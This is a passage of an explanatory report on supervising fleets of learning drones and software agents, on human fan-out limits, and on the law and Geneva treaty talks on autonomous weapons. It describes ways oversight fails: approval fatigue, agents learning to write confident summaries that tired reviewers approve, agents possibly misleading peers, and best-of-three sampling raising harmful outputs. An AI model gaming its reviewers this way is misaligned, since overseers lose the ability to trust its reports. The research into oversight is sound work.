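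The policies must also be different enough to fail independently. The five groups in the pole-balancing experiment trained separately, which helped them outvote bad policies. Shao and colleagues studied a coding agent that instead used the same model to attempt each task three times, then selected one answer. This gave the model more chances to produce something harmful without adding an independent check, and the selection step sometimes picked a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. After the agent adopted this procedure, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

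Agents that share information become more alike, so search drones can end up with the same blind spot. If agents didn't communicate, they would stay independent, and a bad peer would have no messages to corrupt. But they would lose the benefits of cooperation. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), which studies simple repeated choices, predicts that in large networks, learners that cooperate and filter out bad peers will do much better than isolated ones.

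The argument also assumes that agents don't try to deceive one another. But the different goals that are supposed to make the collective safer may also give an agent a reason to mislead its peers.

A rescue service could compromise by letting six of its drones share what they learn and keeping the other two on the frozen model that its engineers tested. If a bad policy spread through the six, the other two could continue the search, but they would be no better at finding people in snow than when they were tested.

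## How many autonomous machines can one person supervise?

Published figures range from fewer than two machines per person to more than a hundred. The number depends on how often the machines need help, how long each problem takes to fix and what counts as supervision. A supervisor can send robots out and deal with breakdowns while giving each robot little attention. Noticing that a robot is doing the wrong thing when it shows no sign of a problem takes much more attention, and the studies with the highest figures did not test whether supervisors could do this.

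### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise effectively. A common estimate, which goes back to work by the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich in 2003, is

fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose each rescue drone can search for 90 seconds before it needs help, and each intervention takes the pilot 15 seconds. After helping one drone, the pilot has time to help six others before the first needs help again, so the fan-out is 90/15 + 1 = 7. Some researchers leave out the "plus one" and divide the whole cycle, including the intervention, by the intervention time, which gives the same answer, 105/15 = 7.

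Better autonomy raises fan-out because each machine can be left alone for longer. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot that could not plan and 2.30 for one that could. *Should we get involved?* (Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner, 2025) cites a surveillance simulation in which one operator could effectively control up to three robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes user studies in which people sent simulated robots on searches, and the benefit of adding robots diminished after about eight.

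Some recent robots need much less help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a person spent helping one robot practise four tasks. On the task that needed the most help, the person stepped in for 42 seconds in about 23 minutes. At that rate, ten robots would take up 30.8% of one operator's time, so in theory the operator could look after about 32. But the paper warns that these averages don't rule out many robots needing help at once or waiting a long time for it.

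### When several machines need help at once

The formula assumes that the drones politely take turns. Suppose instead that they need help at random moments, with the same averages of 90 and 15 seconds. A standard queueing model gives these results:

| Drones | Share of time the pilot is busy | Chance that a drone has to wait | Average wait | Average number of drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
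| 4 | 53% | 41% | 8 seconds | 0.8 |
| 7 | 81% | 74% | 24 seconds | 2.1 |

With seven drones, the pilot is idle for almost a fifth of the time, yet on average two drones are waiting for help or getting it. Waits would be longer if a fog bank stopped all seven at once, because the last drone would wait 90 seconds for help. Drones that have copied one another's skills are also more likely to get stuck at the same time, because they share weaknesses.

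The 15-second figure also holds only if the pilot already knows what has gone wrong. If the pilot needs another 15 seconds to find out, each intervention takes 30 seconds and the fan-out falls to 90/30 + 1 = 4. If finding out takes 45 seconds, the fan-out falls to 2.5.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula's result with people's actual performance. From early trials, the researchers estimated that each drone would need about 25 seconds of attention every 263 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused each seven-minute run three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

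| Drones | Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | Inspection points covered per drone | Points covered by the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 32.1 | about 480 |

With ten drones, roughly the number the formula recommends, pilots got almost twice as much work done as with five, but their awareness of the drones was about a quarter lower. A company that counted only inspection points would choose 15. One licensed pilot called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. The exact figures are uncertain because there were six pilots and their scores varied widely, but the results are a good reason not to treat fan-out as a safe limit.

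A team's size can also change during a mission, for example when drones return from behind a ridge. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of swarms in which one drone vanished, and asked them what colour it was. When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, people tended to rate their workload at least as high as when a swarm of the same size had stayed constant. When it had just grown by eight or more, they made more mistakes. The task is artificial, since software can easily report a missing drone, but the results suggest bringing drones back a few at a time.

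### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence for much larger numbers comes from OFFSET, the DARPA swarm programme that ended in 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the workload of two commanders at the programme's final exercise, in a mock town at Fort Campbell. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team there that aimed to have one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

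Adams's commanders viewed the robots on a three-dimensional map through a virtual-reality headset and gave them tasks rather than steering them. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the job to that of a quarterback, who picks a play and adjusts it. A commander might order a survey of a building, and software would choose the drones and plan their routes. Drones with low batteries automatically requested replacements.

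Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) were in the overload range, and the longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

This is strong evidence against a fixed human limit of eight or ten. But both commanders had helped develop the system, and they had a crew to change batteries and watch for danger. On one of the busiest shifts with a single commander, the swarm had 91 real vehicles and, later, 30 simulated ones. The shift with 140 real vehicles had two commanders. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual part of the workload using a model of a person supervising one large drone. Watching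 is a large part of this job, so the true overload figure could be quite different from 3.1%.

The robots also had an easy recognition task, which was to find printed tags that stood for fighters, civilians and bombs. The commanders had no live video. The exercise therefore couldn't test whether one person would notice a robot mistaking a civilian for a fighter. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognizing real people and objects, with the errors that involves, might add to the workload.

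Unexpected problems seem to have raised the workload more than the number of machines did. The longest overload came while the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to direct 30 simulated vehicles. Another time, the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," one commander said. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) similarly found that operators' heart rate and skin response rose when they had to deal with unexpected problems.

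*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge that planned for very little human involvement. At the first event, its supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong objects in the wrong places, so the team gave the supervisor more control. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew. OFFSET largely left out the task of catching such reporting errors.

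### Taking over after a long watch

OFFSET's commanders were busy, but a pilot whose drones rarely need help may have too little to do. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

Even someone who notices the problem may not be ready to take over. In a 2017 experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A system designed for the average driver would give the slowest ones far too little time. Working out why one of seven drones has stopped is also harder than taking hold of a steering wheel.

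Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The machine does the routine work, so the person gets less practice and loses track of the situation, but still has to handle the rare, difficult cases. A rescue service can reduce this effect by having its pilots fly some searches by hand, though this makes those searches slower.

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, affects people even when they have the information to catch a mistake. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave a simulated flying task to students who were not professional pilots. Half of them had a computer that pointed out events needing a response and was usually right. When the computer missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Students with the computer also often followed its wrong advice when instruments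 they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can detect, classify and fire at incoming missiles largely by itself while its crew watches. On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

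British investigators found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had trained to recognise general threats rather than spot false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

That approach makes sense under heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. Even if the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

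The people who fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide, a screen that repeated the software's mistake, and training that gave them little reason to doubt it, even though on paper they had full control because they could have refused to fire. A second person with the same screen and training would probably not have helped, but a separate source of information about friendly aircraft might have.

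### Spending attention where it matters

One person can supervise more machines if each machine alerts them only when its estimates are uncertain. For example, engineers can give a drone five slightly different detectors and have it alert the pilot when their estimates differ widely. If all five put the chance that a warm spot is a person at about 90%, the drone reports a find. If their estimates range from 20% to 90%, the pilot checks the image. But if all five detectors share a blind spot, they will give the same wrong answer and the pilot will get no alert.

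A statistical method called conformal prediction can determine when a robot asks a person for help. For example, engineers could collect 99 past situations in which they know the right action, and record the score the robot's model gave that action in each. The tenth-lowest score becomes the cutoff. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action that scores at least that high. If only one is left, it acts, and otherwise it asks a person. The robot will keep the right action at least 90% of the time, provided the new situations resemble the old ones, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to snow for a drone trained and calibrated over forest.

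When several machines need help at the same time, the order in which the supervisor helps them matters. Suppose a pilot needs 40 seconds to check a warm spot that drone 2 has detected and 15 seconds to help drone 6 land, but drone 6 has only 50 seconds of battery left. If the pilot checks the warm spot first, drone 6 can't land until 55 seconds have passed, so it crashes. If the pilot helps drone 6 first, there is time for both. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) studies a harder version, in which a farm supervisor has to travel to each broken-down robot and the nearest one may not be the best to visit first.

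In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms that assign a few people to help many robots. The algorithms rank the robots by how much they need help, assign people to those ranked highest and use the people's corrections to retrain the policy, so one intervention can also prevent the need for later ones. The researchers measured performance by "return on human effort", roughly the reward the fleet obtains per unit of help. In tests with 100 simulated robots, and with four real robot arms and two remote helpers, their new algorithm achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the methods they compared it with.

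Allocation matters, but a rescue service should not judge it by return on effort alone, because that measures only efficiency. An algorithm could score well by ignoring a rare problem that takes a person a long time to fix, even if that problem kills somebody.

Interventions also slow the machines down. In simulations by Bolarinwa and colleagues, teams of 4 to 10 robots took longer to complete a request when a human operator stepped in, but less time when the operator worked alongside them. The operator was simulated too, so the result partly reflects how the researchers programmed the operator to behave.

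### People who oversee software agents

Software agents that write code or handle files often stop to ask their users for permission. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on this kind of oversight and describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They cite a study of experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

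Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on agents lose the skills they need to check them. This fits Bainbridge's argument, but the evidence for a lasting loss is still preliminary, and some of it comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. People may also adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people only have to evaluate what a search engine returns, whereas they must authorise an agent's actions. That makes the job harder, but people may still be able to learn it.

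Among other remedies, Mitchell and colleagues propose asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, enforcing breaks, and planting known errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 detections from a drone team, of which 990 are right. Someone who approves everything without looking will be right 99% of the time, so accuracy is a very poor measure of attention. If the service plants 20 false detections, a reviewer who catches 18 is paying attention, and one who catches only 4 needs a rest. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse.

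A supervisor's fatigue can also change how the agents behave. If developers train an agent to win approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve without careful checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not measured it. A search drone that learns from its pilot's confirmations could similarly learn which images the pilot accepts, and these may not always be the ones that contain hikers.

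### When the machines change

A good supervisor knows where each machine tends to fail, but this knowledge can become outdated when a machine gains a new skill. Suppose the pilot has learned that drone 5 misses people in snow and therefore checks its snow images closely. Drone 5 then receives a new skill from drone 3, and now finds people in snow but misses those in deep shade. The pilot, relying on experience from before the change, keeps checking the snow images instead of the shaded ones.

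If each of eight drones accepts one new skill an hour, and the pilot needs five minutes to understand each change, keeping up takes 40 minutes of every hour. The rescue service could hold updates until a break between flights, or accept only one a day. It could also describe each update by its effects, such as "flies lower over snow and misses more people in shade". However, somebody has to discover those effects first, and the drones would gain new skills more slowly, which would remove some of the benefit of sharing them.

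An update can also change fan-out. If it makes the drones need help every 45 seconds instead of every 90, fan-out falls from seven to four, and a pilot with seven drones can no longer keep up. If the drones instead improve and can fly for 600 seconds without help, the formula gives 600/15 + 1 = 41. But a pilot who rarely steps in may need an extra 45 seconds to work out what is happening, which lowers fan-out to 600/60 + 1 = 11.

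Alarms can also go out of date when a drone's model is retrained. Engineers set the cutoff for asking for help using the old model's scores. The new model may score wrong actions highly, so the drone may ask for help less often just when the pilot is least familiar with how it behaves. Engineers would have to set the cutoff again after every update.

None of the human studies described here tested whether supervisors could keep up with machines that learned from one another. OFFSET's software changed during the exercise, but people made the changes, and the commanders were among the developers. Hoque and colleagues measured what the fleet achieved, not what its helpers understood. So the claim that one person can supervise a hundred robots doesn't extend to robots that are teaching one another new skills.

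### How to test whether supervision is real

European law will require people to be able to oversee learning robots, and many ethicists ask for "meaningful human control" of weapons, but neither requirement specifies how many drones a rescue service should give one pilot. The evidence suggests four conditions that the service can test.

| Condition | Test | How supervision has failed, or could fail |
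|---|---|---|
| Time | Cause a dangerous fault without warning at a busy moment, and time how long the pilot takes to make the drone safe | The Patriot crew had about a minute |
| Information | Feed the pilot's display a false detection or an old position, and see whether anything else on it reveals the mistake | OFFSET's commanders saw positions at least half a minute old |
| Understanding | Ask the pilot to predict what each drone will do in 20 situations, then run them in a simulator | Programmers trusted an agent's plan as a guide to its actions |
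| Power to intervene | Send stop orders at random, including over a weak link, and count how many the drones obey | The CAGE cyber-defence simulator discarded orders sent while a defender was busy |

The first condition allows a direct calculation. Suppose a drone is drifting towards a cliff that it will hit in 40 seconds. The alarm takes 5 seconds to sound, and the pilot needs 15 seconds to correct the problem. If the pilot supervises seven drones, the average wait for the pilot's attention is 24 seconds, so the pilot finishes after 44 seconds, too late to save the drone. With four drones, the average wait is 8 seconds, and the pilot saves the drone with 12 seconds to spare. Because the wait can still reach 30 seconds with four drones, the drone should also be able to stop by itself.

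The drones must obey about 300 stop orders without a failure before the service can be fairly sure that they ignore fewer than 1 in 100. The service can send most of those orders automatically, but testing the pilot's understanding takes the pilot's time, and an update can invalidate earlier results. If the drones share skills faster than the service can repeat the tests, the service can let them keep learning but leave new skills switched off until the pilot passes the tests again.

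## What rules apply to weapons that act without a human?

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The general law of war applies to them, but one of its main safeguards, a legal review of each new weapon, works best if the weapon changes little afterwards. In September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on a description of autonomous weapons but dropped two draft clauses about weapons that change. In November, states failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

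### What the law of war already requires

The law of war binds states and people, not machines. A commander who launches an autonomous drone therefore has the same duties as one who orders an artillery strike. The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not joined it but accepts the basic principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

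Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. A drone's software can fail at this in ways its makers don't expect. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, gives the example of a model trained to recognise soldiers with rifles. If the model has instead learned to recognise people holding something long and thin, it may attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch.

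Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It may be lawful to attack an ammunition truck on an empty road but not beside a crowded bus stop. Destroying the truck also brings a greater advantage during an offensive than during a lull. Recognising the truck is not enough to assess either the harm or the advantage, so a commander who lets a drone choose its target must weigh them in advance, for a place and time narrow enough that the judgement will still hold when the drone attacks.

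The third rule is to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object a sensor has detected is one. This is a serious problem for a drone without a radio link, because nobody can check the object it has picked or call off the attack.

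*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the principle of distinction limits when, where and how armies may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The argument is convincing for a ship's missile defences on the open sea, where few civilian objects resemble an incoming missile. It is much harder to see how an army could lawfully send an autonomous drone to look for fighters in a town.

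### Why one review doesn't cover a weapon that changes

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Suppose an army wants to review a drone that attacks military trucks:

1. Engineers describe the drone, its recognition model, its targets and the places where the army will use it.
2. They test the model on 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles, and it mistakes none of them for a military truck.
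3. Lawyers compare the results with the law and approve the drone for use on open roads near the front.
4. In use, the drone receives an update from another drone, which has learned that trucks under white covers are often military.

The update helps the drone find trucks in snow, but it may also lead the drone to attack civilian trucks with white tarpaulins. The army no longer knows the error rate, because step 2 tested a different model. The lawyers' approval in step 3 relied on that test.

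It is legally unclear whether the army now has a new weapon. The drone has the same body, warhead and name as before, and Article 36 does not define "new". Lawyers commonly expect a fresh review when a modification changes what a weapon does. That works for a new warhead, but many small updates could add up to a large change without any one of them prompting a review, as could also happen with factory robots under European safety law.

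### What repeated review would require

The army would need to know which version of the model each drone carries, and it would need a rule for when to repeat the legal review. The safest rule is to compare each version with the last one that lawyers approved, because comparing it only with the previous version would miss small changes that add up.

Each new version would then need its own test, and the tests would have to become stricter. Suppose the army won't accept a model that mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for military trucks. (The law sets no such figure.) A model with exactly that error rate would get through 3,000 pictures without a mistake about

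0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

of the time. That may be tolerable for a single review. But if the drones produce 20 such models, and engineers test each on fresh pictures, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

To bring this back down to 5%, the army would need about 6,000 pictures per test instead of 3,000. Reusing the same pictures would be cheaper, but the drones might learn to do well only on those pictures.

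A computer could run such a test in minutes. The lawyers would take longer because they have to decide whether the drone's new behaviour changes the conditions of its approval. For example, a drone that has learned to recognise trucks in snow will also attack in places where the army has never tested it. The drone would have to keep using its old model until the lawyers decide, and a drone without a communications link could not receive their decision.

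A more practical option is to limit what the drone can learn. An army could let it improve its navigation while freezing the part that recognises targets. Reviewers would still have to consider side effects, such as a new route that takes the drone over a school, but they wouldn't have to reassess every hour what it might attack. The drone would lose the ability to learn about new targets in the field, which is probably the ability that most needs review.

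Governments are still working out how to review even ordinary autonomous weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third expert meeting on the subject, which the Australian government convened in Geneva.

### National policies

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09. According to the edition annotated by CNAS (2023), a US think tank, the directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including munitions that can select targets automatically. The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might meet the standard by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then chooses its own target.

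Under the directive's 2023 text, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need. The directive is also unusually explicit about learning, with a rule on retesting a weapon after machine learning changes it. Because the directive is a department policy rather than a law passed by Congress, the government can rewrite it, and the president ordered an update in June 2026.

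The United Kingdom's policy, set out in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American standard, it allows that involvement to take the form of limits a person sets beforehand.

China's position mentions learning most explicitly. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five features of the weapons that concerned it: they are lethal, act without a human throughout, cannot be stopped, attack indiscriminately and evolve. "Evolve" meant that a weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features, almost none would qualify. The list would exclude a drone whose model doesn't change during use, as well as a learning drone with an off switch.

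Russia says existing law is enough. In the September 2026 meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but said each state should decide what form that control takes. Under that approach, a state could count launching the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia as human control.

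Ukraine's policy reportedly prohibits AI from deciding to attack people. It may contain exceptions for tests or certain targets, but if the accounts of Ukraine's own tests are right, the policy hasn't kept fully autonomous drones out of the war.

### When the supplier sets the limit

In early 2026, Anthropic tried to impose a stricter rule than the government's. It had supplied its AI model Claude to the US defence department under a contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons.

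The department replied that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This is a reasonable concern, because voters can't remove a company's managers, and a commander can't make plans that depend on a tool its maker may withhold. But a supplier knows its product's weaknesses, and makers of ordinary equipment routinely state which uses are unsafe.

On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

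The dispute also showed how easily a buyer can get around one supplier's limit. Within hours of the president's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The agreement's published terms barred the model from directing autonomous weapons by itself wherever law or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every attack, that clause is weaker than an outright ban. Such contracts also don't affect an army that builds its own small recognition model for a cheap drone.

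### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The CCW restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto.

States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to United Nations (2025). This meant the experts could draft possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding. The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

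The report's definition covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript of the last day's session, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers intended. The chair also said that the definition treats a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks picked out by an officer, differently from a category, such as any tank in the area. If the officer names only a category and the machine decides which targets to attack, the system can still count as autonomous.

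EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out a difficulty with networks. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated", but the final version covers components "operating together". In a network, one sensor may spot a target, another confirm it and a third machine attack, and these roles can change during a mission. States might therefore have to review sensors that are not weapons. If drones share what they learn, an unarmed scout that supplies a recognition model might also count as part of the weapon that uses it.

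The report requires "control and human judgement" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of war. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control", and the word order was one of the most disputed points. Pakistan had explained that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether civilian harm would be excessive, while control means being able to act on that decision, for instance by stopping an attack. According to Hankyoreh 21, states including Portugal and Pakistan objected that in the new order, "control" could mean control by a machine with no human involved.

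The wording probably changes little for a state that already wants people in charge, but it makes a permissive reading easier for other states to defend. Turkey put such a reading on record before the report was adopted, stating that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct human control.

### What the final report left out

In the last week, the experts removed several stricter clauses from the June 2026 draft. One would have required weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel said that some of these terms were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham then offered definitions that included recording a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions so that investigators can reconstruct them. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for a system that learns, and Pakistan answered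 that nobody was asking for it.

Pakistan made the stronger argument in that exchange, because armies already accept weapons that are only fairly predictable. An artillery shell rarely lands exactly on its target, but gunners know roughly how far off it will be. A weapon that learns in use poses a problem because the size of its likely error may change.

Another clause dropped from the draft would have banned using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Israel argued that the law only obliges an attacker to make a reasonable assessment from the information available. The United States considered the clause redundant because another one already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the draft without objection and only restated existing law. If the United States and Austria were both right, keeping the clause would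 have given reviewers a clearer test without adding to states' obligations.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final version also omits earlier references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. The organisation still considered this version a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The Red Cross proposals

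The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that bans two kinds of weapons and limits the others. The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the clauses on predictability and foreseeable effects, but states removed them a few weeks later.

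The second ban would cover autonomous weapons aimed at people, including any "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

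Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and a drone in a trench line that civilians left long ago may endanger few others. But the drone still has to detect surrender, which can take a soldier only a second, by dropping a rifle or raising a hand. A tank usually remains a military object whatever its crew is doing, although the crew may also be trying to surrender.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. This would exclude, in the ICRC's example, a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. The bus may stop being a lawful target within hours, and an autonomous weapon might not detect the change.

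Both the ban on targeting people and the limit on targeting objects would be harder to enforce if a weapon kept learning. A drone approved for attacking tanks might learn that a group of soldiers usually means a tank is near and start homing in on the soldiers, even though nobody had decided to build a weapon aimed at people.

### Why states disagree about a treaty

States that want a treaty argue that existing law was written before machines could select targets, and that each government now interprets it differently. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and that the technology is moving too fast for another round of discussion. South Africa said that more discussion would be hard to justify after more than ten years of it.

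Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In Resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the draft "with a view to future negotiations". By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

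Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States preferred voluntary norms and said experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed". India favoured continued deliberations. It was concerned that a new framework could stigmatise useful technology, and said that countries face different security threats.

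The United States is right about modifications, which France also listed among the unfinished issues. But states could settle such details during treaty negotiations as well as before them. Russia is also right that existing law applies, though that doesn't establish how often an army must review a weapon that changes.

A stronger argument against a treaty is that the countries most likely to use these weapons might not join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and several European states near Russia decided in 2025 to leave it. Yet most countries have stayed in, and many have destroyed their stockpiles. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly restrain most armies, though not the largest ones.

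### The November conference

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a majority-backed proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 became weaker with each draft. On Friday afternoon, the text referred to a "framework protocol". The next version described an instrument with binding and non-binding parts and kept a presumption that it would be a protocol, but that presumption was later dropped. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed.

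On November 21, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, the expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view has some merit, since the group can now draft an instrument instead of a list of elements, but any state can still block the draft.

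Supporters of a treaty have two other routes. One, which Panama raised in September, is Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that support negotiations would be enough, but they and the others might still disagree about whether the conference could adopt anything without consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had pointed to the growing number of states ready to negotiate. Those states could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as others did for mines, and no opponent could veto it.

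### Which proposals cover learning after deployment?

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have had states ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A separate clause called for a review of any modification that significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. The June 2026 draft still had clauses on both matters, but the final report has neither.

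| Proposal or policy | What it would mean for a weapon that learns in use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | No significant change to mission parameters without a person, and a review of important modifications | Both clauses dropped by September 2026 |
| Final expert report | No specific rule on either matter | Adopted, but not binding |
| ICRC proposals | No ban on learning as such, but a ban if the weapon's effects become unpredictable | States removed the relevant clauses |
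| China's 2018 paper | Evolving beyond human expectations is one of five features of the weapons of concern | A national position |
| US Directive 3000.09 | New testing if learning changes the weapon's operating state | US policy, subject to revision |
| November 2026 mandate | No specific rule | Drafting to follow in 2027 and 2028 |

Even the December draft did not clearly cover a weapon that learns to identify its targets differently. Suppose a person orders a drone to attack tanks within one square kilometre. If the drone adds trucks to its list, it has changed its mission parameters. If it instead learns to identify tanks more loosely, the order stays the same, but the drone may now attack tractors. The clause on modifications could have covered this, but it did not specify whether a change counts if the weapon makes it itself or receives it as a skill from another weapon, or how to treat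 many small changes that are significant only in total. The United States and France have said they want to keep discussing modifications, so the experts could take up these points when they meet again in 2027.

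## Who is responsible when no person made the decision?

People decide to build, buy and launch an autonomous drone. Philosophers disagree about whether those decisions make anyone responsible if the drone later does harm that nobody intended or could predict. If the drone has a frozen model, someone usually took the risk knowingly. Such a person is harder to find if the drone has kept learning since its last test, or if it copied the harmful behaviour from somebody else's machine.

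### The argument for a responsibility gap

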